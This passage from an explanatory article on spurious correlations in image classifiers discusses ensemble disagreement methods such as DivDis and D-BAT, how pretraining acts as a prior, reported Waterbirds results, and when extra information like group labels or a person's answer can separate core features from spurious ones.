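An engineer doesn't know this proportion in advance, since measuring it requires labels. Training networks to disagree also takes more compute than standard training. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) describe the existing approach as computationally demanding and propose a version that can handle larger problems.

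Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) continue this line of work in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, with a method that also learns a set of possible concepts instead of a single one. They point out that much research relies on labelled examples that break the correlation, and that the right answer is underdetermined without them.

### Does pretraining supply the missing prior?

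Disagreement alone does not guarantee that any of the classifiers is useful. Suppose there are four test images, all waterbirds. Seven classifiers could each label at most two images correctly, with any two classifiers agreeing on at most two images. They would disagree widely, yet none would be more accurate than a coin toss. Benoit and colleagues prove a general version of this, with almost twice as many classifiers as test images, for networks flexible enough to give any set of answers.

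DivDis and D-BAT nevertheless often succeed with two classifiers, so the networks must already favour useful rules. Pretraining is one likely reason. A network that has learned to recognise thousands of objects may use bird shapes more readily than an untrained network would. In the example with colour and shape, pretraining might shift the prior odds from 99:1 in favour of colour to 4:1 in favour of shape, and the learner would then classify a green zero correctly without any counterexamples.

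This is a good reply to the claim that the two-rule argument makes learning from a perfect correlation hopeless. It is consistent with the argument because the additional information comes from the pretraining data. How much this information helps is hard to predict. The pretrained network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on perfectly correlated Waterbirds images could recognise the birds' shapes but still gave the background too much weight.

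Benoit and colleagues found that the performance of DivDis and D-BAT depended heavily on the network design and the pretraining method. The second-best combination scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best, and no combination was best on both datasets they tried. ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict performance either, since the network with the highest ImageNet accuracy did poorly in all these tests. Training more classifiers did not make up for a worse starting network. On Waterbirds without minority images, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy with its second-best network stayed at 57.1% as the number of classifiers increased from two to five.

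The best network design can even depend on the unlabelled images when the labelled training data stays the same. With one set of unlabelled images, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% and ResNet-18 reached 56.7%. With another set, the fully connected network reached 55.4% and ResNet-18 reached 77.0%.

Engineers can also choose different priors. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) trains one model that favours shape and another that favours texture, then lets each label unlabelled images for the other. If the shape model does not easily pick up a misleading texture, its labels can steer the texture model away from that texture. This method again assumes that the correlation does not hold in the unlabelled images.

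### What extra information is enough?

Each kind of extra information can separate the core feature from the spurious one only under certain assumptions:

| Extra information | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Environment labels | The core feature has the same relation to the label everywhere, and the relation of each spurious feature varies enough between environments |
| Time, place or other metadata | The metadata meet both of ZIN's conditions |
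| Unlabelled images from the new setting, plus a few labels | The images break the correlation, and at least one candidate classifier uses the core feature |
| A few group labels | Someone knows the spurious feature, every group has examples, and the network's representation contains the core feature |
| A person's answer about one image | The candidate rules disagree about the image, and the person answers correctly |
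| Pretraining on other data | It favours the core feature strongly enough in this particular task |

Querying a person can be very efficient if the system selects the right image. A single classifier that relies on the background would not query a person about the pelican in the forest, just as the game-playing agent did not when it passed the coin. If one head used the background and another used shape, they would disagree about the pelican, so DivDis would select it. If 5% of the biologist's answers were wrong, relying on one answer would pick the wrong head 5% of the time. A majority vote over three such images would reduce this to 0.7% if the mistakes were independent.

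The biologist might be able to choose a head without a picture from the new setting. Lee and colleagues made heat maps of the regions that influenced each head in the images that paired digits with cars and trucks. One head used the digit and the other used the vehicle, so a person who knew that the vehicle mattered could choose the right head from a single training image.

Choosing the head that uses shape would help the survey identify the pelican. The survey would still need a separate way to reject an empty lake, because nothing in the training prevents both heads from labeling it "waterbird".
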